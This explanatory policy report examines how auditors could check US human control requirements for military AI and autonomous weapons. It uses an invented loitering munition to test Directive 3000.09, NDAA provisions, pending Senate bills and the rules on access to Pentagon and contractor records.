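# Checking human control requirements for military AI through procurement and audit records

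## What human control requirements are and what it means to verify them

A human control requirement is a rule that a person must make, approve or be able to stop a specified military decision. The United States has several that apply to military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023. Another, in the defense policy law for fiscal year 2025, concerns the use of nuclear weapons. Verifying such a requirement means using records to determine whether people kept the required control. Most of these records are routine documents such as budget requests, contracts, review memoranda, test reports and logs.

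Suppose an auditor is reading one of those logs for an invented loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. The Army bought it through an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The munition has two modes. In the homing mode, an operator picks a vehicle on the video feed and the munition flies into it. In the search mode, the operator draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and launches the munition, and the software chooses the vehicle. The log contains a time, coordinates and the words "approved by operator". The munition then destroyed a truck, and the auditor has to decide whether the Army obeyed the rules.

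The auditor can't settle it from those three words. If the munition was in search mode, the operator may have approved the launch without ever seeing the truck, and US policy can allow that. If it was in homing mode, the operator did choose the truck, but the Army may still have broken its own rules because the operator was untrained or the commander used the weapon in a way nobody had tested. The auditor needs to know what kind of system this was, which rule governed it and what the other files contain.

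### Kinds of system

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator, as the invented munition does in search mode. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can also fire without anyone's consent, but it is designed to let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches the display, ready to halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of "fire and forget" guided missiles, which steer themselves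 to a target that a person has identified.

Officials and journalists often describe these classes by saying that the human is "out of the loop", "on the loop" or "in the loop". These terms can mislead because the primer contrasts "on the loop" weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive counts them as autonomous. Under the directive, then, a weapon with a stop button can still be autonomous. The directive also treats a weapon with both an autonomous mode and a less autonomous one as autonomous for the purpose of senior review. In that review, top defense officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The invented munition therefore can't avoid review just because soldiers will mostly use it for homing.

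The directive is also fairly strict about what counts as selecting a target group. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but telling the munition to hit any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the machine. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The change is smaller than it sounds, since the directive defines an operator as a person, but it is a good reason to quote the edition in force. The primer, updated in March 2026, still has the older wording.

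Decision-support systems, which rank, recommend or summarise information for a person who then decides, are harder to classify. One example is a program that sorts through drone video and gives a commander a ranked list of possible targets. The directive covers only weapons, so on a plain reading it excludes such a program, even if the commander accepts every suggestion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this distinction no longer makes sense because software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon, and that the definition should change to include it.

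Suppose that, for the invented munition, ranking software feeds the operator's screen, puts the truck at the top of the list and allows four seconds for a decision. The directive permits software to cue and prioritise targets in a semi-autonomous weapon provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. If the operator clicks on the truck, a person has formally selected it, but the click doesn't establish whether that person decided anything in those four seconds. The Pentagon's public assurances don't establish this either. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to the story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same story described a revised targeting doctrine, approved that April, that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action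 and a human monitors it.

### Kinds of rule

A statute binds the department, and only Congress can change it, with the president's signature or by overriding a veto. The relevant statutes are mostly sections of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. For example, Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver under Directive 3000.09. A waiver is a formal decision to skip a required review for a named system.

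Not every provision in a statute sets a requirement that an auditor can check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 prohibits the department from acquiring AI systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while section 5304, on commercial spyware, expresses the "sense of Congress". An official could violate section 1532 through a specific acquisition, but not section 5304, at least not in a way an auditor could document.

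The nuclear provision is closer to the weaker kind. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, declares a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action. Under that principle, nobody carries out a nuclear order without a deliberate act by a person. Only Congress can amend the section, but the quoted words give no named official a task or a deadline. Presidents make similar statements on their own authority, as the Trump administration did in a May 2026 report on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and can withdraw them without anyone's approval.

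A directive binds the organisation that issues it. Directive 3000.09 covers the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) and the other parts of the Department of Defense. On its own, it does not bind contractors or civilian intelligence agencies. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service describes this standard as flexible and says it does not amount to manual control. The department can change the text without a vote in Congress, but it must notify the defense committees within 30 days.

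The text is likely to change, if it has not changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that. Whether the department has issued the new text is unconfirmed, so anyone judging a recent engagement should first establish which edition was in force that day. The memorandum binds the executive branch, but the president can replace it at will, and it gives outside parties no right to enforce it in court.

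A contract term binds the government and the company that signed it, and they can change it by amending the contract. It can be stricter than the directive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, complained to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the AI company Anthropic's terms of service blocked uses the department wanted, including battlefield management and weapons development. A columnist in The Cipher Brief, relying on news reports, wrote that a revised Anthropic contract with the National Security Agency dropped the Pentagon's "any lawful use" language and restricted the processing of data on American citizens. The company and the agency agreed to that limit without a directive requiring it.

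Some contract clauses about control, however, concern the government's control over its supplier rather than an operator's control over a weapon. The White House memorandum, for example, calls for clauses to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially modify it without government approval. Finding such a clause in the agreement for the invented munition would not tell an auditor anything about the operator's control over the munition.

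### Four things a record can show

Records may show four things about human control. The first is that the programme required it. For the invented munition, the evidence could be a line in the agreement obliging the company to supply an abort control. The second is that the design allows it, which could be shown by an interface specification that includes the abort control and connects it to something. The third is that it worked in testing, where reports may show that trained soldiers pressed the control and the munition turned away. The fourth is that people exercised control in use, which logs, orders and witness statements may show. Most people mean this last one when they ask whether a human was in charge, and it is the hardest of the four to document.

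The Department of Defense builds a similar progression into the directive. Before formal development, senior reviewers must verify that the design "incorporates the necessary capabilities" for human judgment. Before fielding, they must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" it. After that, combatant commanders are responsible for using the weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training and approval. Because the fielding requirement is only to "allow" judgment, even a flawless approval establishes only that soldiers could exercise judgment with the weapon, and the officials who sign it can't know whether soldiers will.

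Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. The maker of the hypothetical munition can agree to the abort clause and then deliver software in which the abort command waits behind a video upload. If the engineers get the design right, the command may still fail to arrive in a test where the opposing side jams the radio link. If the tests go well with one operator watching one munition over an empty range, a short-handed unit may still give one operator twelve munitions six months later. Success at a later step also doesn't show that the earlier ones succeeded. A conscientious operator may exercise real judgment with a weapon whose contract never mentions human control, and a thousand clean logs are little evidence that the abort control works if nobody ever had to use it.

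### From budget request to use

Every stage of a purchase produces records, and the records from each stage tend to relate to a different one of those four things. For the invented munition, they would look roughly like this.

| Stage | Documents | What they bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Justification papers sent to Congress | Money and purpose; at most a hint that the weapon has an autonomous mode |
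| Contract | The other transaction agreement, its statement of work, later amendments | Whether anyone wrote the rule into the programme |
| Review before formal development | Senior approval, or a note on why the weapon needs none; preliminary legal review | Whether the design allows control |
| Testing | Test plans, data and reports | Whether tests demonstrated control |
| Review before fielding | Second approval or note; final legal review; any waiver | Whether officials accepted the demonstration |
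| Fielding | Operator training certificates, doctrine, unit procedures | Whether the unit was ready to exercise control |
| Use | Mission orders, incident reports and the engagement log, a time-stamped record of what the system proposed, what the operator did and what followed | Whether people exercised control |

Budget papers can be enormous and still contain little about human control. At the hearing where Michael testified, Senator Joni Ernst said the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones in large numbers, had gone from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion for fiscal 2027, The Cipher Brief reported. A researcher can use such a figure to decide where to look, but not to establish who decides to fire.

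The reviews are more useful, partly because the directive calls for a document whether the weapon needs approval or is exempt. If a programme office believes its weapon is exempt, Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to require the office to record that conclusion, once before formal development and again before fielding. An auditor who finds neither an approval nor an exemption note for the hypothetical munition therefore has a reason to investigate, even without evidence about how the weapon performs.

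When those papers are due depends on the definitions of formal development and fielding. For programmes below the largest size, formal development begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. A prototype project may have no event with that name, in which case people will argue about which event is equivalent. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the buying route. The definition expressly mentions prototyping efforts and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. If the Army ships forty of the invented munitions to a unit abroad, labels the shipment "for experimentation" and makes the munitions available for real missions, it has still fielded them under the directive's wording.

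That boundary is becoming somewhat harder to maintain. Project Agincourt is the Pentagon's effort to bring its scattered drone programmes under a single command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems scale. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes them as adding that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Requiring proof in the field is reasonable, but where combat serves as the test, the same logs must serve as both the demonstration and the record of use, and the approval that should precede fielding must be dated before the combat.

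The organisations that keep the records may also change. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, most of the funding and purchasing appears likely to stay with the military services. The article also describes a Senate proposal for the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which was still under negotiation in late November 2026, that would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. That command would then test the weapons it uses, so an auditor would have reason to want a second opinion on the test reports. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a November 30 memo in which West and Strasiser noted that, without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Responsibility for a programme, and perhaps its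 records, could therefore move without new legislation.

Reused safety reviews are a smaller problem. A September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on counter-drone weapons sets a ten-day target for legal reviews and directs the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An auditor may therefore find an Army review in a Navy file and have to check that the two services had the same configuration.

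Software makes that check harder, since an update can change how a weapon behaves while its name and casing stay the same. The test report and the engagement log need to refer to the same version. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since September 8, 2026, that requires developers to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This helps trace how a program was developed, but it doesn't replace a record of which targeting software was on the munition on the day of the engagement.

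### Who does the checking

- Congress writes the statutes, votes the money and questions officials. Senator Ruben Gallego, for example, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would protect troops and civilians under a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the department for Congress.
- The department's inspector general audits and investigates from inside, with independence that a statute protects.
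- The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees realistic weapons testing and approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes and of others under the office's oversight.
- Contracting officers sign the agreements and hold companies to the terms.
- Outsiders, mainly journalists, researchers and advocacy groups, work from what officials publish, release on request or leak. They can be a long way behind: the revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg's reporters saw is unclassified, yet NDTV noted that the newest edition open to the public dates from 2018.

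## Turning legal wording into claims that can be checked

Auditors need a written requirement to check against, and they need to know its legal status before they interpret it. In early December 2026, most of the American wording about human control of conventional weapons was in a Pentagon directive or in bills that Congress had not passed. An auditor who quotes one of those bills as law may accuse the Army of breaking a rule that doesn't exist yet.

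### Law, policy and proposals

The enacted provisions mostly require officials to report, plan or assess. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, for instance, requires the department to tell Congress about waivers, but does not require it to hold the reviews. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research group, highlights two other requirements of the same act: a steering committee of senior officials to form policy on advanced AI, and a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses. Both may eventually affect human control, but neither requires anything of operators or commanders.

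Directive 3000.09 goes further. It is policy, not law, but it is the main rule an auditor of the hypothetical munition would apply today.

Congress may change this through the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version late on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10 by a vote of 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026) and sent it to the full Senate on June 15 as S. 4784 (*Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The most relevant sections of S. 4784 are 1647, on policy for autonomous weapons and AI; 1651, on guidance and prohibitions for certain AI; and 1653, on human oversight of the use of force.

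Senate passage of the bill is unconfirmed. The last action that the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) lists is the withdrawal, on July 23, of a motion to take up the bill. *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, a Common Dreams article from about December 2, refers to a section 1217 "approved by" the Senate, which would suggest that the bill had passed. But the committee's text also has a section 1217 on the same subject, so the writer may have meant only the committee. Negotiators do seem to have been working on a final text, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also reported, and party leaders seem to have been considering attaching it to a government funding bill. A final act may have replaced the wording below, so it is worth checking before using it.

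If the negotiations fail, the bills lapse when this Congress ends. Democrats take over the committees on January 3, 2027, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair Senate Armed Services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate committee took most of its text on autonomous weapons from a bill Reed co-wrote, so the same wording could well come back.

Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the Senate committee's main requirements. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and design and use weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee also sets requirements more specific than the directive's general standard. Systems would have to let operators supervise them,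 give people a way to intervene or terminate, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law.

It would also prohibit using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties sought that ban in 2023 with the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Congress never enacted that bill, though some web pages treat it as law.

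The House version would require the department to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. It is easy to check whether the department has issued a new text, but whether that text contains anything an operator could violate depends on its drafters. For example, if the update extended the directive to mission planning, it could cover the ranking software that feeds the invented munition's screen, software that the 2023 edition leaves out.

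Behind the committee texts are several free-standing bills, mostly from Democrats:

- Reed and Senator Chris Coons introduced the main one in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, on June 8. Liang reports that the committee's language largely tracks it.
- Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4, in collaboration with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee also used substantial parts of their proposal, presumably including the phrase in the title.
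- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2. It would ban most autonomous weapons.
- Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on June 8. Its stated purpose is to set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin has a separate proposal, the AI Guardrails Act.

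An introduced bill is not legally binding, and an auditor can't learn much from its title. "Human authority in lethal operations" could describe a rule that an operator must approve every shot or a rule that someone must install an off switch.

Other countries' rules need the same sorting. In the United Kingdom, an act of Parliament would bind the Ministry of Defence, while the ministry can revise its own policy statements. It is unconfirmed whether Britain has a binding domestic rule specific to autonomous weapons or only policy, so a comparison with American law shouldn't assume either. A diplomat's promise at a conference is an even weaker standard to audit against, even if it sounds firm.

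### Five questions for a sentence

Once the status is clear, an auditor can put five questions to the sentence:

1. Who has the duty?
2. Which act does the sentence regulate: designing, buying, fielding or using the weapon?
3. What must a person do?
4. What are the exceptions?
5. Which record would show that the duty-holder complied, and which would show the opposite?

A clause in the Coons-Reed bill requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. The duty falls on the secretary, although soldiers do the monitoring. One operator falling asleep doesn't by itself show that the secretary failed. A unit that never had enough operators to watch its munitions would be much better evidence, especially if headquarters knew.

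The clause regulates deployed weapons, so it probably does not cover a test flight over an empty range. It requires human monitoring, which does not include choosing the target or approving the shot. Another subsection lists ten exceptions. The auditor would want to see duty rosters and the control station's logs.

For the invented munition, the resulting claim might be that whenever a munition was in the air on a real mission, a trained operator had its video feed on a screen and orders to watch it. A roster that assigns one operator to twelve munitions would count heavily against that claim, and so would a station log that shows nobody signed in.

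The word "consistently" is still ambiguous. Suppose the invented munition flies behind a hill and the operator loses the video for ninety seconds. One lawyer could argue that monitoring with gaps isn't consistent, and another that a short, predictable gap is fine. The auditor doesn't have to settle this at the start, and it is usually better to write down a strict reading and a lenient one and check the records against both. If the unit fails even the lenient reading, there is no need to argue about the word. If it fails only the strict one, the auditor should report that the finding depends on a legal interpretation.

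The verb in a requirement also affects what evidence an auditor needs. "Allow" and "enable" are about design, so a specification or a test report may be enough to check them. "Exercise" is about conduct, which nobody can verify from a specification. "Ensure" usually means that an official must arrange for somebody else to do something, so the auditor needs evidence about both of them.

Here are the five questions applied to five provisions.

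| Provision and status | Who has the duty | Regulated act | Required human act | Exceptions | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, check before fielding (policy in force, revision due) | Senior reviewers | Fielding | None fixed; people must be able to exercise "appropriate" judgment | Exempt classes of weapon; waivers | Signed approval and the tests behind it, or a note on why the weapon is exempt |
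| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 NDAA (law) | The department | Waiving a review | None | A finding that a weapon needs no review isn't a waiver | The waiver and the notice to Congress |
| Senate committee text (proposed) | The department | Design and use | None fixed; operators must be able to supervise and to intervene or terminate | Unconfirmed | Interface specification, test reports |
| Coons-Reed bill, monitoring clause (proposed) | Secretary of Defense | Deployment | Monitoring | Ten categories | Rosters, control-station logs |
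| Gillibrand bill, weapons ban (proposed) | The department | Developing, buying, fielding or using an autonomous weapon | None; the bill bans the weapon | Four categories, if the secretary certifies the system | Contract or specification that shows an autonomous mode |

Only the monitoring clause specifies an action that a person must take, namely watching. The Gillibrand ban is the easiest of the five to check, because the evidence is a design document that exists long before anyone fires the weapon.

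A ban on a class of weapons doesn't determine who decides to use the weapons that remain, which Gillibrand's proposal covers in a separate section. For each high-consequence use of AI that the department approves for operations, the secretary would have to ensure that there is "a clearly identified accountable human decision-maker" or a chain of them. Those people would need documented orders, training on how the system fails, and "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or shut it down. The words "practical ability" are useful to an auditor because a test report can document when an operator has only the authority, for example when jamming blocks the command to abort a munition.

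The section also has weaknesses. It gives the decision-maker access to the reasons behind a recommendation only "to the extent technically feasible", and all the requirements apply "as appropriate to the application". A chain of decision-makers can also be long enough for each person to plausibly shift responsibility to the next, so the auditor's claim should name one person for one decision wherever the records allow.

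### The invented munition under these rules

For the log entry about the destroyed truck, an auditor might begin with these claims under the rules in force:

- Before the Army fielded the munition, senior officials approved the version with the search mode, or the programme office recorded why it needed no approval.
- The tests behind that approval covered the software that was on the munition that day.
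- The operator had completed the required training.
- The commander used the munition within its approved conditions, such as the size of the search area and the time limit.
- If officials waived a review, the department told Congress.

An auditor can check each of these claims without knowing what the operator was thinking. Even together, the claims don't establish that the operator used good judgment about the truck. In search mode, appropriate judgment may consist of drawing a sensible search area on a map.

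Under Gillibrand's bill, the log would hardly matter to the inquiry, because the Army would already have committed a violation by buying the munition. The bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons, and this munition's search mode is such a mode. The other exceptions cover supervised defence of crewed platforms and staffed installations against fast or massed attacks, interception of surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, so none of them applies to a munition that hunts for trucks.

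The Army could respond by ordering the company to remove the search mode. The auditor would then need evidence that the code was gone. If a menu setting only hid the mode from soldiers, a technician might be able to make the weapon autonomous again in five minutes.

Gillibrand's bill would impose obligations even for the homing mode if the ranking software supported that mode. The bill's list of high-consequence uses includes "target recommendation for lethal operations", so it covers decision-support software that the directive does not. The bill sets no minimum time, and in the four seconds that the hypothetical screen allows, the operator might have access to the reasons for the ranking without having time to read them.

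### Problems in the Coons-Reed bill

Much of the Coons-Reed bill went into the committee's text. The bill appears to fix the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by defining two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose "little to no risk to human life or safety", and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high.

These are levels of danger, and neither specifies a human action. The hypothetical munition's Level 2 rating means that a malfunction could kill people, but it doesn't show whether an operator has to pick the truck, approve the attack or keep watching.

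The definition doesn't make sense in the sentence that uses the term. The secretary must ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. If those levels are risk categories, personnel must "exercise" a moderate to high risk to human life. The drafters may have anticipated this problem, since they defined the weapon levels only for the purposes of the paragraph about sorting systems into categories. But that leaves the phrase undefined in the rest of the bill, where it is about as open to interpretation as it was in the directive.

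A weapon's level also has no consequences, because Level 1 and Level 2 weapons go through the same reviews. "Artificial intelligence capabilities" have their own pair of levels, and for them Level 2 adds only a privacy assessment.

The levels for AI capabilities also, oddly, leave out harm to bystanders. A capability reaches Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal or health data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the mission. If the invented ranking software put a school bus above the truck, the danger to the children wouldn't count towards Level 2 unless the mistake also threatened the mission. I doubt that anyone intended this, but an auditor has to apply the wording as written.

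An auditor can still check that somebody assigned a level and that the level fits the weapon. Assigning Level 1 to a loitering munition with a live warhead, for example, would be wrong under any interpretation.

A second difficulty is that one of the bill's exceptions can be read in two ways. The bill exempts some categories of autonomous weapon systems from its policy, general requirements and reviews, including "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Taken literally, this exception covers nothing, because no weapon system fits that description. A department lawyer could argue for a more generous reading that exempts everything except weapons. The ranking software would then be exempt from the reviews, even though the bill repeatedly applies them to AI capabilities as well as to weapons.

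The drafters may have used "systems" to mean physical machines, such as driverless supply trucks, and "capabilities" to mean software, which would resolve the problem. But the bill doesn't define an AI capability, so this reading is a guess. The clause would be harmless in a rule that covered only weapons, but this bill also covers software, so a programme office could cite the clause as a reason to skip the review. An auditor should look for a memo that makes this argument.

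Another exception covers weapons that no human operator continuously monitors. The secretary must complete a review and determine that such a weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary must then notify the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. If no committee objects within 30 days, the exception applies.

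So the committees can consent by doing nothing. The bill doesn't define what counts as a committee's objection, which could lead to a dispute over whether a letter from the chair is enough or the members have to vote. The 30-day period also doesn't stop for a recess, so a notice that arrives at the start of August might take effect before most members have discussed it.

This exception leaves better records than most of the bill. These should include a completed review, a written comparison, a dated notice and any objection. If the department never verified a supervised alternative, the secretary arguably has nothing to compare the weapon with and can't use the exception.

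The exemption has broad effects, though. The monitoring duty doesn't apply to an exempt weapon, and neither does the requirement that operators keep a means of shutting it down. The bill's special duties for DOT&E probably don't apply either, because they cover only systems under the general policy. An exempt weapon is still subject to a separate prohibition on lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined.

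It is only partly clear how much of this survives in S. 4784. The heading of section 1647 matches the heading of the Coons-Reed bill's main section word for word. The Arms Control Association account shows that the committee kept the call to "maximize uses" of the technology, the standard of appropriate judgment and the testing duty, and that it added requirements including fail-safe mechanisms and records of target selection. It is unconfirmed whether the committee kept the two levels, the exception for systems that aren't weapons or the 30-day clause, and the matching heading isn't enough to establish this. Section 1653 needs a separate check because an exception to the requirements of section 1647 wouldn't necessarily apply to it.

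### Flexible standards and fixed prohibitions

These drafting problems reflect a disagreement about what a good rule would look like. Supporters of a flexible standard can point out that weapons and battlefields differ too much for one required human act. A sailor can't approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. An operator who sends a munition to search for tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes faces a different decision from one who sends it over a town for an hour. A single rule for all these cases would be either too strict to let the ship defend itself or too loose to be of much use in the town.

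Legislators can write exceptions for ship defenses, as Gillibrand did. Her bill permits supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and staffed installations against fast or massed attacks, provided they engage only military equipment. But somebody has to foresee each case. For instance, the Coons-Reed bill also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, while Gillibrand's exception for platforms requires people on board. A gun that protects an uncrewed ship could therefore be lawful under the Coons-Reed bill and banned under Gillibrand's. The difference may be deliberate, since there's a decent argument that a machine shouldn't be free to fire merely to save another machine, but it shows how much depends on which exceptions a bill lists.

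Safety is a more uncomfortable argument for flexibility. If an autonomous munition hits fewer civilians than one that a tired operator steers over a bad video link, requiring the operator will lead to more civilian deaths. The Coons-Reed exception for unmonitored weapons rests on this possibility. I don't think it can be dismissed, but the comparison depends on the quality of the tests, and the department that wants the weapon would also be the one making the comparison. A lower average error rate also leaves open who is responsible for a particular bad strike.

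The best argument for a fixed prohibition is that a violation can be proved. If the law bans the search mode, a specification that includes that mode is proof. Violations of an "appropriate" standard are much harder to prove, because the officials who approve the weapon also decide what is appropriate. A flexible standard may also weaken under pressure. In a long war, officials can require slightly less human involvement with each new approval without any single approval looking like a breach.

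Defenders of flexibility can partly answer this by arguing that the department could keep a flexible standard and still write down what it considers appropriate for each weapon and type of mission. For the invented munition, that might be a maximum search area, a maximum flight time, one operator per two munitions and no use in towns. An auditor could check each of these limits. The directive already makes commanders responsible for using a weapon consistently with its approval, but this does little to constrain them if the approval's conditions are vague.

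People can also follow a fixed rule without serving its purpose. If Congress required an operator to select every target, the operator could comply by hurriedly clicking the top item in the hypothetical munition's ranking. To require more than a click, Congress would have to regulate the conditions in which the operator chooses, such as the time available, the information on the screen and the number of weapons per operator.

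Written conditions for each weapon seem more useful for checking than an undefined standard or a single required click. They don't settle the moral question of whether some weapons should exist. Someone who believes that no machine should ever choose a human target will want a ban, however well the size of the search area is documented.

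## Who can obtain the records

Written conditions for a weapon help an auditor only if the auditor can find out whether the Army followed them. For the invented munition, the Army holds most of the records, but the manufacturer may hold the source code and its own test results. Nobody outside the Defense Department has an unrestricted right to all these records, and the defense secretary can limit even the department's inspector general.

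### Asking the department

GAO has the broadest general right to obtain records. Section 716 of title 31 requires federal agencies to give it information about their duties, activities and finances. If the Pentagon delays, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send a formal request that the Pentagon has 20 days to answer, and can eventually sue.

The law limits GAO's power to sue for records, though. GAO can't sue over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It also can't sue if the president or the budget director certifies that a record falls under certain disclosure exemptions, such as the one for internal deliberation, and that releasing it would substantially impair government operations. In practice, GAO almost never sues. Its best-known attempt, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ended in 2002 when a judge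 dismissed the case. Classification alone doesn't prevent GAO from getting records, since it has staff with security clearances, but disputes over who needs to see which records can take months.

The inspector general can subpoena documents from companies. But section 408 of title 5 lets the defense secretary stop an audit that needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. An inquiry into why the hypothetical munition hit the truck would probably need operational plans, so the secretary could stop it. The secretary would find it harder to justify stopping an audit of whether the programme office wrote an exemption note.

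The secretary can't do this in complete secrecy. The inspector general must tell the responsible committees of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons. (Congress renumbered this law in 2022, so older guides cite a different section.)

### What Congress receives and what it has to demand

The defense committees get some records without asking. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a waiver notice under section 1061 must include the rationale, a description of the weapon and how long the department expects the waiver to last. The department must send the notice within 30 days and keep it unclassified, although it may add a classified annex. The fiscal 2025 act also requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

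If the Army gave the hypothetical munition a one-year waiver in 2026 and still relied on that waiver in 2028, section 1061 wouldn't require a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues warn that older waivers might not appear in the annual reports either.

The department must also assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, but this requirement might not cover the ranking software. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so software used by only sixty munition operators wouldn't qualify.

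Congress can also remove reporting duties. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a proposal that would eliminate roughly 40 of them. It is unconfirmed whether those include the autonomous weapons reports.

The committees have to request everything else. In March 2026, for example, Senator Jim Banks wrote to request a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's new AI steering committee. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the department had set up that committee, and the law didn't require the department to disclose it.

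If a request for records fails, a congressional committee can subpoena them. Subpoenas are difficult to enforce against officials. The Justice Department handles criminal contempt cases, and it generally won't prosecute an official who withheld records because the president claimed executive privilege, the right to keep certain executive communications confidential. A civil suit to enforce the subpoena may still be unresolved when the Congress that brought it ends.

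Access also depends on who is asking. Individual members can write letters, as Senator Gallego did about the directive, but only a committee can compel an answer. In November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers, the White House Counsel wrote to senior Democrats that their demands weren't committee requests because they did not yet chair the committees. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) describes these letters and an instruction that agencies get White House approval before employees agree to testify. The Counsel's objection expires on January 3, 2027, but the approval requirement has no end date.

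### Asking the company instead

A committee that can't get the records from the Army could ask the munition's manufacturer for them. President Trump made that harder on November 20, 2026, with Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting*. The order requires contractors and subcontractors to immediately notify the White House and their contracting agency of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency deems privileged.

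Companies that don't comply with the order risk losing their contracts and future government business, although agencies only have to consider these penalties, not impose them (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* quotes the order's stated reason, which is that agencies will be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors" if they can't count on confidentiality. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional".

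The order probably doesn't make a company's test results privileged. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order creates no blanket privilege for business records and no safe harbour from contempt of Congress. If a committee asked the hypothetical manufacturer for the results of thirty abort tests, the claim that they were confidential executive communications would look weak. But the company would still have to notify the White House, and the order sets no deadline for the review that follows, so the delay may last until after the committee's hearing.

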